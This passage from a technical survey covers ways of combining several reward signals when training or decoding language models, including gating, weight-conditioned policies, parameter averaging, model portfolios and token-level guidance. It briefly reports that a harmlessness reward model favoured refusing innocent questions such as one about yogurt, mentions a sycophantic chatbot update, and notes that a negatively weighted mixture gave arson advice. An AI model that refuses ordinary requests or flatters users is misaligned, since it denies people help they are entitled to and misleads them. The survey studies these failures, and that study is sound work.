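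For a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$, SAW's measure is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 0.33 for a reward that 90% of responses earn and 2 for one that 20% earn, so the rarer reward gets 86% of the weight. SAW therefore favours correctness only while correctness is the harder objective. In He and colleagues' tool-calling run, correctness levelled off before format did, so SAW shifted weight to format. Developers can counter this by multiplying SAW's weights by their own priorities.

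SAW also needs scores with a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to a score changes its mean but not its standard deviation. SAW's gains were small. With GRPO, tool-calling accuracy rose from 32.6% to 33.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 0.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. But SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, whereas Lu and colleagues' gradient method added 159% to 189%.

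None of these adaptive rules distinguishes a hard objective from a broken scorer. If a faulty check rejects most correct answers, its average score stays low, and both AMRP and SAW increase its weight.

### What a gate requires

Gating works best when one reward is clearly primary, though it can handle several auxiliary rewards at once. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness, brevity and negative answers together, its accuracy was 45.2% with TAG and 1.8% with the plain sum. But a support chatbot may have to be both helpful and safe, and gating either reward on the other doesn't settle how much helpfulness to give up for safety, or the reverse. Open conversation often has no answer key to gate on, and gating on user approval could reinforce flattery like that of the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

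The policy also has to earn the primary reward sometimes, because TAG gives no signal on a prompt where every rollout is wrong. Easier prompts, more rollouts or partial credit for correct steps can help at the start of training.

The problem that a gate is meant to fix can also be hard to see in a weak model's accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B initially solved a set of mathematics problems only about 6% of the time. Training it on the plain sum of the rewards cut its answers to a typical length of eight tokens, yet its accuracy was 17.2%, almost the same as the 17.9% with TAG and not far below the 20.1% from training on correctness alone.

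## Training one or a few models to cover many trade-offs

Training with fixed reward weights produces one policy with one balance between objectives. But an online shop may want a brisk assistant for parcel tracking and a patient one for complaints, and a general chatbot may let users set the balance themselves. The direct solution is to train a separate policy for every weighting. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this for harmlessness and helpfulness with Llama-2-7B. Their eleven runs, which varied the weights in steps of 0.1, took 102 GPU hours. At that rate, covering four objectives in the same steps would take about 2,650 GPU hours.

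Developers can instead train one policy that takes the objectives' weights as input, average the parameters of a few specialised models, or keep a small set of models chosen so that at least one suits each weighting.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

A weight-conditioned policy $\pi(y\mid x,w)$ receives the weights $w$ along with the prompt. At each training step, the developers' program draws a weighting at random, adds it to the prompt, samples a response and scores it on every objective. The reward is the sum weighted by those same numbers, so the policy maximises

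$$\mathbb E_{w\sim p}\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,w)}\Big[\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of training weightings. A refusal that scores 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness earns 0.8 after the instruction "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and 0.2 after the reverse. The policy therefore earns more if it responds differently to the two instructions.

Four methods from 2024 led up to this design. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores, rather than weights, in the prompt. Developers score existing responses, add the scores to the prompts and fine-tune the model to reproduce each response. To serve a user, they must know the range of each reward so they can convert the user's weights into target scores. Directional Preference Alignment also specifies the trade-off in the prompt and trains the model by rejection sampling.

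The other two use the user's weights to adjust the network's parameters. Conditional Language Policy keeps several copies of some parameters and combines them according to the weights. Panacea uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the network's large matrices frozen and add a small trainable correction to each. It writes the correction as $\sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$ and sets some of the strengths $s_i$ to the user's weights, multiplied by a scaling factor, so changing the weights changes every adapted layer.

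### Making the policy follow the weights

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, add a penalty for ignoring the weights. Their method, MOC, maximises

$$c_1\sum_k w_k J_k-c_2\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{MSE}(\bar r,w)-0.1\big),$$

where $J_k$ is the usual PPO objective for reward $k$, $\bar r$ is the vector of normalised average rewards and MSE is the mean squared difference. At each step, MOC chooses $c_1$ and $c_2$ to find an update that improves both terms, if one exists. It estimates this from the advantages instead of computing a full gradient for each term, and the team could train a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU.

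The researchers trained Llama 2 on eleven weightings for each of two pairs of objectives, then used Kendall's tau to test whether the balance of rewards followed the order of the weights. A tau of 1 means perfect order and 0 means no relation. MOC scored 1.00 on both pairs, while Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91. MOC also kept the right order for weightings between those it had trained on. With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together, its average tau was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context. In a two-objective test with Qwen2.5-7B, removing the penalty lowered tau from 0.96 to 0.56.

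Correct order is a modest requirement because a model can meet it even if its policy at a weight of 0.3 differs from the one that separate training at that weight would have produced.

The penalty also treats each weight as a target score. He and colleagues normalise a reward as $(r-\mu)/(2\sigma)+1$, with a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An average reward therefore becomes 1, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a reward one standard deviation below average, and a weight of 0 to two below. As a result, the penalty can push down the reward for an objective with zero weight, which a plain weighted sum would ignore. Lowering the reward is probably acceptable for humour, but not for harmlessness.

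### Choosing which weightings to train on

Lee and colleagues draw the weightings used in training from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter per objective. With two objectives, parameters of (5, 5) give mostly even weights, (1, 1) makes all weightings equally likely, and (0.5, 0.5) gives more weightings that heavily favour one objective. Of the three, (5, 5) worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues, who also put weights in the prompt for online DPO, had to tune the Dirichlet parameters for each benchmark.

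Training on the average score over weightings can also lower the score on hard weightings. Suppose 10% of weightings are hard. A change that raises the score by 0.1 on the other 90% and lowers it by 0.1 on the hard ones raises the average by 0.08, so training favours it.

Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, moves the distribution towards the weightings with the lowest scores as training proceeds. Before each policy update, it samples eight weightings, generates a response for each and ranks the responses on every objective. From these ranks it estimates $g_i$, the amount by which raising the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha_i$ would raise the average weighted score, and updates

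$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\alpha_i\,e^{-\eta g_i}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, parameters of (1, 1) and estimates of 0.5 and −0.5, the new parameters are 0.95 and 1.05. The average weight on the second objective rises from 0.5 to 0.525. PPO then trains the policy on weightings drawn from the new distribution.

MAESTRO selects weightings on which the policy scores low, rather than those on which it can still improve. When two objectives conflict, even the best possible policy has a lower weighted score at intermediate weightings than at the extremes, so MAESTRO may keep training on a weighting that the policy already handles as well as it can.

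### Learning the training weights with the policy

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, use a second network to choose the training weights. Each round has four steps.

1. The weight network reads the prompt and outputs a weighting, and the policy responds under it.
2. Reward models score the responses, and the best 70% become training data.
3. With the weight network frozen, the policy learns to make those responses more likely under the weights it received.
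4. With the policy frozen, the weight network moves towards weights that make the same responses more likely. It also moves towards reference weights proportional to $e^{r_k/\tau}$, which come from the rewards.

With $\tau=0.5$, a response that scores 1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness gives reference weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The larger weight goes to whichever scorer returned the higher number, so adding a constant to one scorer's output changes the weights. They do not measure what a user wants. After training, users can supply their own weights in place of the network's.

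In one comparison, training with learned weights worked best, and random weights worked better than weights taken directly from the reward scores. On dialogue with Qwen3-4B, the method's plotted front lay outside that of Rewards-in-Context for both harmlessness against helpfulness and helpfulness against humour.

The weights enter the policy only at the last step before it chooses a token. A small network turns them into a vector and adds it to the policy's final internal state. For given weights, this shifts each token's score by the same amount at every position. The shift can make apologies more likely in general, but the rest of the model, most of which stays frozen, still determines where an apology fits.

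### Averaging models trained on single rewards

*Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids training on weightings altogether. Developers fine-tune one model per reward, all from the same starting model, and average their parameters:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k.$$

Two objectives require two training runs, however many weightings the developers want to offer.

Averaging the parameters of unrelated networks usually produces nonsense. For example, a network that computes $a_1\max(0,b_1x)+a_2\max(0,b_2x)$ returns $x$ when $a_1=b_1=1$ and $a_2=b_2=-1$. Swapping its two units gives a second network that also returns $x$. Averaging the two networks sets every parameter to zero, so the averaged network always returns 0. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly avoid this problem because their units still play matching roles.

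If fine-tuning also changes the parameters only slightly, the network's outputs change roughly in proportion. Averaging the parameters then roughly averages the logits, the scores that the network converts into token probabilities. This is close to what the weighted sum requires. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for reward $k$ multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r_k/\beta}$. Averaging the logarithms of these policies with weights $w_k$ gives

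$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)\Big),$$

which, once normalised, is the optimal policy for the weighted sum. For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, each response earns 1 on one reward and 0 on the other, and $\beta=0.5$. Each specialist gives its favourite a probability of 88%, so their log-odds for the first response are 2 and −2. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 1, or a probability of 73%, exactly as if one policy had trained on the weighted sum. With real text the match is only approximate, because the model normalises its probabilities at every token.

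The average becomes less reliable when training has pushed the specialists far apart. Suppose there is also a compromise response that scores 0.8 on both rewards, and $\beta$ is only 0.05. In theory, each specialist gives its own top response a probability of 98%, the compromise 2% and the other specialist's top response about two in a billion. Averaging these exact log-probabilities equally gives the compromise 99.5%. However, training almost never samples a two-in-a-billion response, so it barely corrects the model's estimate of that probability. If each specialist instead gives the other's top response a probability of one in a thousand, the compromise gets only 22%.

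Later methods change what goes into the average. Bone Soups (2025) trains each model on a skewed mixture of rewards, such as 0.7 and 0.3, then corrects for the skew when merging. For example, to reach weights of 0.6/0.4, it combines three quarters of a model trained at 0.7/0.3 with one quarter of a model trained at 0.3/0.7. Lee and colleagues found that the front collapsed for some mixtures, especially 0.6/0.4, which the original paper recommends. This may be because models trained at 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 hardly differ. HoE (2026) extracts adapters from existing single-objective models and trains only small routers that mix the adapters nearest to the requested weights. Other methods mix the models' next-token probabilities during generation instead of averaging their parameters.

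### Comparing the two approaches

Lee and colleagues compared both approaches on Llama-2-7B. The last three columns show the lowest weighted score across the tested weightings, averaged over five training seeds.

| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 0.41 | 0.67 | **−0.18** |
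| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | **9.0** | **0.76** | **1.08** | −0.28 |

MAESTRO did best on both dialogue tasks and took less than half the computing time of any other method. It did not have this lead on summaries, where the two reward models barely conflicted. When the researchers replaced the summary-quality scorer with another model, MAESTRO gave almost the same response at every weighting. Even separately trained policies differed only slightly, so there was little trade-off to learn.

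The team also rescored the dialogue responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply, which suggests that it had overfit to the reward models used in training. The rescoring also showed that, on one dataset, the original harmlessness model had rewarded every method's policies for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt.

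Rankings of the older methods vary between papers. Rewards-in-Context had a larger hypervolume (the size of the region of scores that a set of policies matches or beats) than Rewarded Soups in experiments by He and colleagues. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on dialogue, though with different prompts. Neither paper compares MOC with MAESTRO.

### A small set of models

A developer may not need a continuous range of policies. Kim and colleagues look for a portfolio, a small set of models that contains a good choice for every weighting. Let $J_w(\pi)$ be a policy's expected weighted reward minus any KL penalty, and $\mathrm{opt}_w$ the best value that the training method can reach. The portfolio $P$ has to satisfy

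$$\max_{\pi\in P}J_w(\pi)\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}_w-\delta\qquad\text{for every weighting }w.$$

Their algorithm, PALM, takes two tolerances, $\mu$ and $\alpha$. With $d$ objectives, it guarantees $\varepsilon\le2\mu$ and $\delta\le3d\alpha R_{\max}+2\mu f_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the total size of the rewards and $f_{\max}$ the penalty. The number of models is at most

$$d\Big(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac1\alpha\Big)^{d-1}.$$

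This limit is far too loose to plan with. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it allows about 557 models for two objectives and 86 million for four.

In practice PALM needs far fewer policies, because it trains one only where the existing ones might not be good enough. For any fixed policy, $J_w$ is linear in the weights. The best value $\mathrm{opt}_w$ is the maximum of these linear functions, so between two weightings where it is already known, it cannot exceed the straight line joining the two known values.

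Suppose training on each of two objectives alone gives policies that score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). At equal weights, no policy can score above $(0.9+0.8)/2=0.85$, but the better of these two scores only 0.60. PALM therefore trains a third policy at those weights, which scores (0.75, 0.70), or 0.725 at equal weights. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the limit is now $(0.9+0.725)/2\approx0.81$, and the first policy scores 0.75. That is within 8% of the limit, so a developer who accepts a 10% shortfall can skip training a policy for these weights. At the end, PALM removes any model that the others make unnecessary.

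The table shows the largest portfolio reported for each task and its worst shortfall on the test weightings. The last column gives the shortfall for the same number of models at evenly spaced weights.

| Task | Objectives | Candidate weightings | Policies tried | Models kept | PALM's shortfall | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | **2.3%** | 4.5% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | **0.04%** | 1.0% |
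| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | **under 0.01%** | 1.0% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | **6.8%** | 14.6% |

PALM tried more policies than it kept, while the evenly spaced portfolios included every policy tried. For the safety and assistant tasks, the policies were made by mixing existing models' probabilities, without new training. The shortfalls are measurements on 20 to 200 weightings rather than guarantees, because Kim and colleagues tuned the tolerances without enforcing all of the theorem's conditions.

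Spacing the weights evenly can waste training on models that behave almost alike. On a question about killing rabbits for fun, the policy with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as the one with all its weight on the second objective. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a different answer.

A nearly optimal score doesn't guarantee the balance that a user wanted. In the worked example, a user who puts a quarter of the weight on the second objective gets a policy that scores only 0.3 on it. Its score on the first objective makes up for this.

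### Which to choose

A weight-conditioned policy suits two or three objectives when users want a continuous setting and the developer can do only one training run. MOC is worth considering if the setting has to change behaviour in a consistent order, and MAESTRO if no weighting should perform badly. Neither paper tests more than three objectives on language tasks, and MOC's control was already looser with three. It is safer not to let users adjust the weight on harmlessness, or at least to set a minimum for it.

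Averaging takes almost no extra work to try if a developer already has specialists fine-tuned from the same model. The middle weightings need the most testing, because neither specialist was trained on them. A developer starting from scratch would have to train one specialist per objective, which took about twice as long as MAESTRO in Lee and colleagues' two-objective comparison.

A portfolio suits products that offer a few presets, especially if people have to review each model before release, because they can examine five fixed models more thoroughly than every setting of a continuously adjustable model. With many objectives, it helps to reduce the list first. Kim and colleagues built their HelpSteer portfolios on four weakly correlated outputs of ArmoRM, and the shortfall grew only moderately when they tested the portfolios on all 19 outputs.

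Training a separate policy is still the most direct method when one particular weighting has to be right. Meeting a target rate, such as a limit on needless refusals, still requires a constraint.

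## Combining rewards while the model generates

Developers can also apply the rewards while the model writes each answer, without changing its parameters. An online shop could then make its assistant more cautious by changing one number instead of retraining it. However, every answer takes more computation.

### Best-of-n with several rewards

Best-of-$n$ extends easily to several objectives. The system scores each of the $n$ responses on every objective, applies the combination rule and returns the one with the highest combined score. Because the responses are complete, the rule can be a weighted sum, a product or a gate, and the scorers can include unit tests. The method also works when developers can't see the model's token probabilities.

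With 16 candidates and three reward models, each answer takes 16 generations and 48 scorings. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) timed best-of-16 with a 2-billion-parameter model on one processor. It took 1.0 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 0.32 for a single response. The wait only roughly tripled because the processor can generate candidates in parallel, but the model generated 16 times as much text. The user sees nothing until every candidate is finished.

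Good candidates become rarer as objectives are added. If a response has a 50% chance of satisfying each objective, independently of the others, a set of 16 responses has a 99% chance of containing at least one that satisfies two objectives, but only a 40% chance of containing one that satisfies five.

Drawing more samples brings diminishing returns. As Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, the KL divergence between best-of-$n$ and the original model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. This bound is 1.84 for 16 samples and 3.17 for 64, so quadrupling the number of samples less than doubles it.

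### Changing the odds of each token

Token-level guidance writes a single response and adjusts the model's probabilities at every step. It imitates the closed-form optimum, which multiplies a response's reference probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_k w_k\,q_k(x,y_{\le t})\Big),$$

where $q_k$ scores the unfinished response on objective $k$. Suppose a customer asks about mixing two cleaning products, and the model would start with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Careful" 20% of the time. "Sure" scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and "Careful" scores the reverse. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the combined scores are 0.4 and 0.8. If $\beta=0.2$, the odds of "Careful" rise by a factor of $e^{2}\approx7.4$, and its probability rises to 65%.

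Finding a reliable $q_k$ is the hard part. ARGS, an early method, scored unfinished text with an ordinary reward model trained only on complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can give unfinished responses any scores, because its training loss never involves them. In an extreme case, it scores every unfinished response zero, so the reward has no influence until the last token.

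Another option is to finish the response after each candidate token and score the result. Transfer-Q shortens this by adding only 20 tokens to each of ten candidates. In tests in *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), Transfer-Q still took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 8 seconds for ARGS.

### Scoring unfinished responses

The exact optimum does define a score for an unfinished response. If $R$ is the combined reward of the finished response, the score is

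$$q^*(x,y_{\le t})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)\big].$$

The expectation covers every possible continuation, so nobody can compute it exactly for ordinary text. Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, replaces it with a value function, a network that predicts the average final reward if the original model writes the rest:

$$V_k(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb E_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_k(x,y)\big].$$

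Developers can train the reward predictor by sampling complete responses from the original model and fitting the prediction at every token to the final reward. A second version, CD-Q, fits each prediction to the average prediction one token later and uses the actual reward only at the end of the response.

The average ignores how much the outcomes vary. Suppose half the continuations after one token score 1 and half score 0, while all continuations after another score 0.5, so both tokens have a value of 0.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the exact scores are 0.72 and 0.50, because after the first token, later guidance could still steer the response towards a good ending. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores an unfinished response by its best possible completion, which would give 1 and 0.5.

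Value functions suit weighted sums because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Developers can therefore train one value function per objective and choose the weights later. Separate value functions don't work for a product of rewards. If half the continuations are helpful but unsafe, and half are safe but useless, with each scoring 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, both values are 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.25, but the product for every finished response is zero. A product needs a value function trained on the product itself.

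Mudgal and colleagues also used value functions to choose among short blocks of text. The system samples several continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest value and repeats. When they rewarded longer responses, choosing among six blocks at a time with CD-Q matched best-of-50 in length and KL divergence. On helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding single tokens helped little and choosing blocks helped much more, but neither matched best-of-$n$.

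In one test, rewarding only helpfulness and harmlessness made the responses longer. Adding a length penalty restored the original length but reduced the quality gain. Neither change required retraining. The value functions also worked with larger models from the same family, although they had learned to predict a smaller model's continuations.

Rashid and colleagues instead cut both responses in each preference pair to the same length and trained a reward model to give the start of the winning one a higher score. On Reddit summaries, their method got an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 2.20 for best-of-10. But on the general requests in the UltraFeedback dataset, best-of-10 scored 1.15 and their method 0.21. The extra computation depends on the size of the reward model, which scores ten candidate tokens at every step. With a reward model a twentieth of the base model's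 size, guidance added 47% to the computation, while best-of-10 added 900%.

### GenARM: a reward made of token scores

GenARM avoids the problem by building the reward from token scores in the first place. Its reward model is itself a language model, with token probabilities $p_k$, and the reward of a response is the sum of their logarithms:

$$r_k(x,y)=\sum_t\log p_k(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to this sum, using ordinary preference pairs. In principle, the restriction loses no generality, because subtracting $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from any reward turns it into the logarithm of a probability. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the preferences and the optimal policy stay the same.

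During generation, each reward model multiplies the next-token probabilities by its own, raised to a power:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\prod_k p_k(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_k/\beta}.$$

Generating each token takes one pass through the base model and one through each reward model. With a single 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a base model of the same size, GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds. GPT-4 rated GenARM's responses better than those of ARGS in 65% of comparisons and worse in 26%. Against a model trained with DPO, GenARM won 48% and lost 45%.

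With separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM achieved better trade-offs than parameter averaging and about the same as retraining for each weighting. Xu and colleagues still had to account for the scales of the two rewards, and let the coefficient on harmlessness go up to 5 but the one on helpfulness only up to 1.

### Combining specialists by geometric mean

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from policies that developers have already trained on single rewards, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Parameter averaging only approximates the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards, but the specialists' probabilities determine it exactly. If each policy $\pi_k$ is optimal for its reward $r_k$, the ratio $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{r_k/\beta}$, so the best policy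 for the weighted sum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k\left(\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{w_k}=\prod_k\pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}.$$

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. This leaves a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, which can be computed without the rewards.

Suppose the reference model gives response A with probability 0.6 and response B with probability 0.4. A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while B scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The table uses $\beta=0.5$ and weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety.

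| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| Safety specialist | 0.169 | 0.831 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.280 | 0.416 |
| After normalising | **0.403** | **0.597** |

Training directly on the combined reward, which is 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, would give the same probabilities.

If the specialists were trained with different KL coefficients, the geometric mean optimises $\sum_k w_k r_k/\beta_k$ instead. Halving a specialist's coefficient therefore doubles the effective weight of its reward.

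Shi and colleagues apply the formula one token at a time and choose the token with the highest product. This is only an approximation, because normalising at every token ignores later disagreements between the specialists. Suppose two specialists both start with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. They agree on everything after "Yes", but "No" has two possible endings, and each specialist gives a different one probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. With equal weights, the geometric means for the complete responses are 0.5 for "Yes" and $0.5\times\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.15$ for each "No" response. Normalising these gives "Yes" a probability of 62.5%. Normalising at every token instead leaves the first choice at 50/50, because the first-token probabilities don't reflect the disagreement after "No". GenARM also normalises at every token, so it has the same limitation.

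In tests with Llama-2-7B and three equally weighted objectives, this method, called multi-objective decoding, achieved 12.8% more overall reward than parameter averaging. Retraining the model for each weighting still balanced harmlessness and humour better.

The team also mixed three existing models: a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models tuned for safety and general quality. These don't share a reference model, so the derivation no longer guarantees the result. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1% on a coding benchmark, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights it scored 22.0%, lower than any of the three models alone.

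A negative weight reverses an objective. A mixture with weights of 5 on a helpfulness specialist and −4 on a harmlessness specialist gave advice on arson. A service that lets users set the weights should therefore reject negative ones.

### One reward model for all objectives

Running a separate reward model for each objective takes time, and separately trained models may conflict when combined. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains one token-level reward model that takes the objectives' weights $w$ as input. It adds a low-rank correction $B\,W(w)\,A$ to the network's matrices. Part of the small matrix $W(w)$ is the same for every weighting, and a linear layer computes the rest from $w$. Each training step draws a random weighting and minimises the weighted sum of the objectives' Bradley-Terry losses.

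*UniARM* (February 2026) computes one set of shared features $h$, then scales and shifts them according to the weights: $\tilde h=(1+\gamma_w)\odot h+\eta_w$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors element by element. An additional loss trains the model on which response scores higher under the combined reward.

Both teams tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B as the frozen base model. The table shows the hypervolume and the average reward, combined using the weights requested each time. Higher is better for both.

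| Method | Hypervolume, PARM's tests | Combined reward, PARM's tests | Hypervolume, UniARM's tests | Combined reward, UniARM's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | **113.4** | **2.59** | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | **129.2** | **3.58** |

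In both sets of tests, GenARM has a larger hypervolume than multi-objective decoding but a lower combined reward. It produces good trade-offs between the objectives, but they often don't match the weights it was given. Lin and colleagues may have put GenARM at a disadvantage by using weights that summed to one, without the larger harmlessness coefficients in GenARM's own experiments. Part of UniARM's lead may come from fitting the evaluators, because its training procedure labels response pairs with open-source reward models, and models of this kind also scored the test responses.

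A high score also doesn't guarantee a sensible compromise. When a user asked how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught, PARM with equal weights listed ways to reduce the risk, beginning with filing only accurate claims.

The time saved depends on the sizes of the models. With three objectives and 1.1-billion-parameter reward models guiding a 7-billion-parameter base model, PARM took 39.0 seconds to generate 512 tokens, compared with 48.4 for GenARM. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and a 13-billion-parameter base model, PARM and UniARM each took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 18.6 for GenARM.

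*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) returns to one token-level reward model per objective and treats their influence on the frozen model as a game.

### Protecting the worst-off objective

All these methods need someone to choose the weights. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), which Son and colleagues developed, chooses them anew for every block of text. It solves

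$$\max_\pi\;\min_{w}\;\lambda\sum_k w_k V_k(x,y_{\le t};\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $V_k(x,y_{\le t};\pi)$ is the expected value on objective $k$ after $\pi$ chooses the next block. The system samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each and estimates every candidate's value on every objective. It then searches for the least favourable weights and keeps the best candidate under them.

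Suppose three candidates have values for helpfulness and safety of (0.9, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). Equal weights select the first, with a score of 0.65. Ignoring the KL penalty, the least favourable weights are about 0.39 and 0.61, and they select the more balanced second candidate, with a score of 0.60. As with any minimum, the objectives' scales have to be comparable.

Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma-2-2B on helpfulness and harmlessness. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the original model's response. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same block-by-block method with equal weights and 54.6% for GRPO training with equal weights. With about a thousand prompts, the 1.5-point gain over equal weights could be chance. The difference was more informative on UltraFeedback, with five objectives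 scored by ArmoRM, where equal weights improved the other objectives but lowered safety, while RMOD raised safety. RMOD also beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, although both did worse as the number grew.

Finding the weights added less than 5% to RMOD's running time, but generating and scoring the blocks was slow. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, about ten times as long as generating a single ordinary response.

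### Compared with training

The table shows what each method requires before and during use.

| Method | Trained beforehand | Run for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ | Only the scorers | $n$ complete responses and every scorer |
| GenARM | One token-level reward model per objective | Base model and all reward models at every token |
| PARM, UniARM | One token-level reward model | Base model and one reward model at every token |
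| Multi-objective decoding | One policy per objective | All policies at every token |
| RMOD | One value function per objective | Several candidates for every block, scored on every objective |
| Weight-conditioned policy | One policy | One policy |

Guidance suits developers who are still looking for the right weights, or who can't afford to train a large model. Training takes less compute than guidance once the model generates enough answers. MAESTRO, the weight-conditioned method from Lee and colleagues, took about nine GPU hours to train on a 7-billion-parameter model. On a smaller model, RMOD would add nine hours of generation time over about 11,000 answers of 100 tokens each.

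The base model also limits what guidance can achieve. If the base model produces a correct solution once in a thousand samples, the 16 samples drawn for best-of-16 will include one only 1.6% of the time. Token-level guidance can make rare continuations more likely, but it depends on a reward model that may have seen few similar responses. Guiding a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter GenARM reward model recovered a little over 70% of the improvement from training the large model with DPO. Xu and colleagues didn't test GenARM on mathematics or coding.

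Developers can combine training with guidance during generation. Mudgal and colleagues applied CD-Q to a model already trained with DPO and needed only 8 candidates per block to reach a trade-off that otherwise took 32. Son and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on responses that RMOD had produced. The resulting model won 57.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, close to RMOD's 59.1%, and generated 100 tokens in only 0.32 seconds.

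## Reward models for individual users

A single reward model cannot satisfy everyone when users want different things. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the majority's choice disappoints the other 49%. A reward model that accounted for each user's preferences could satisfy everyone, but reward models normally learn from thousands of comparisons, and few users will answer more than a couple of dozen questions.

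### A few weights per person

The main method learns a set of scoring features from many people, then estimates only a few weights for each new user $u$:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

One shared network outputs the features $\phi_k$, and a negative weight on a feature means that the user dislikes that quality. Nobody has to name or rate the qualities. The training data are ordinary choices, each with an anonymous ID for the person who made it, and training fits the features and all users' weights together.

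For a new user, the developers freeze the features and fit only the weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, do this with a penalty on large weights, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_s\log\sigma(w^\top d_s)+\frac{\beta}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $d_s$ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's in comparison $s$.

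Suppose the features are brevity and friendliness, and $\beta=0.5$. A new user makes three choices. The last three columns show the predicted probability of each choice.

| The user chose the response that was | $d_s$ | At the start | After one step | Final fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
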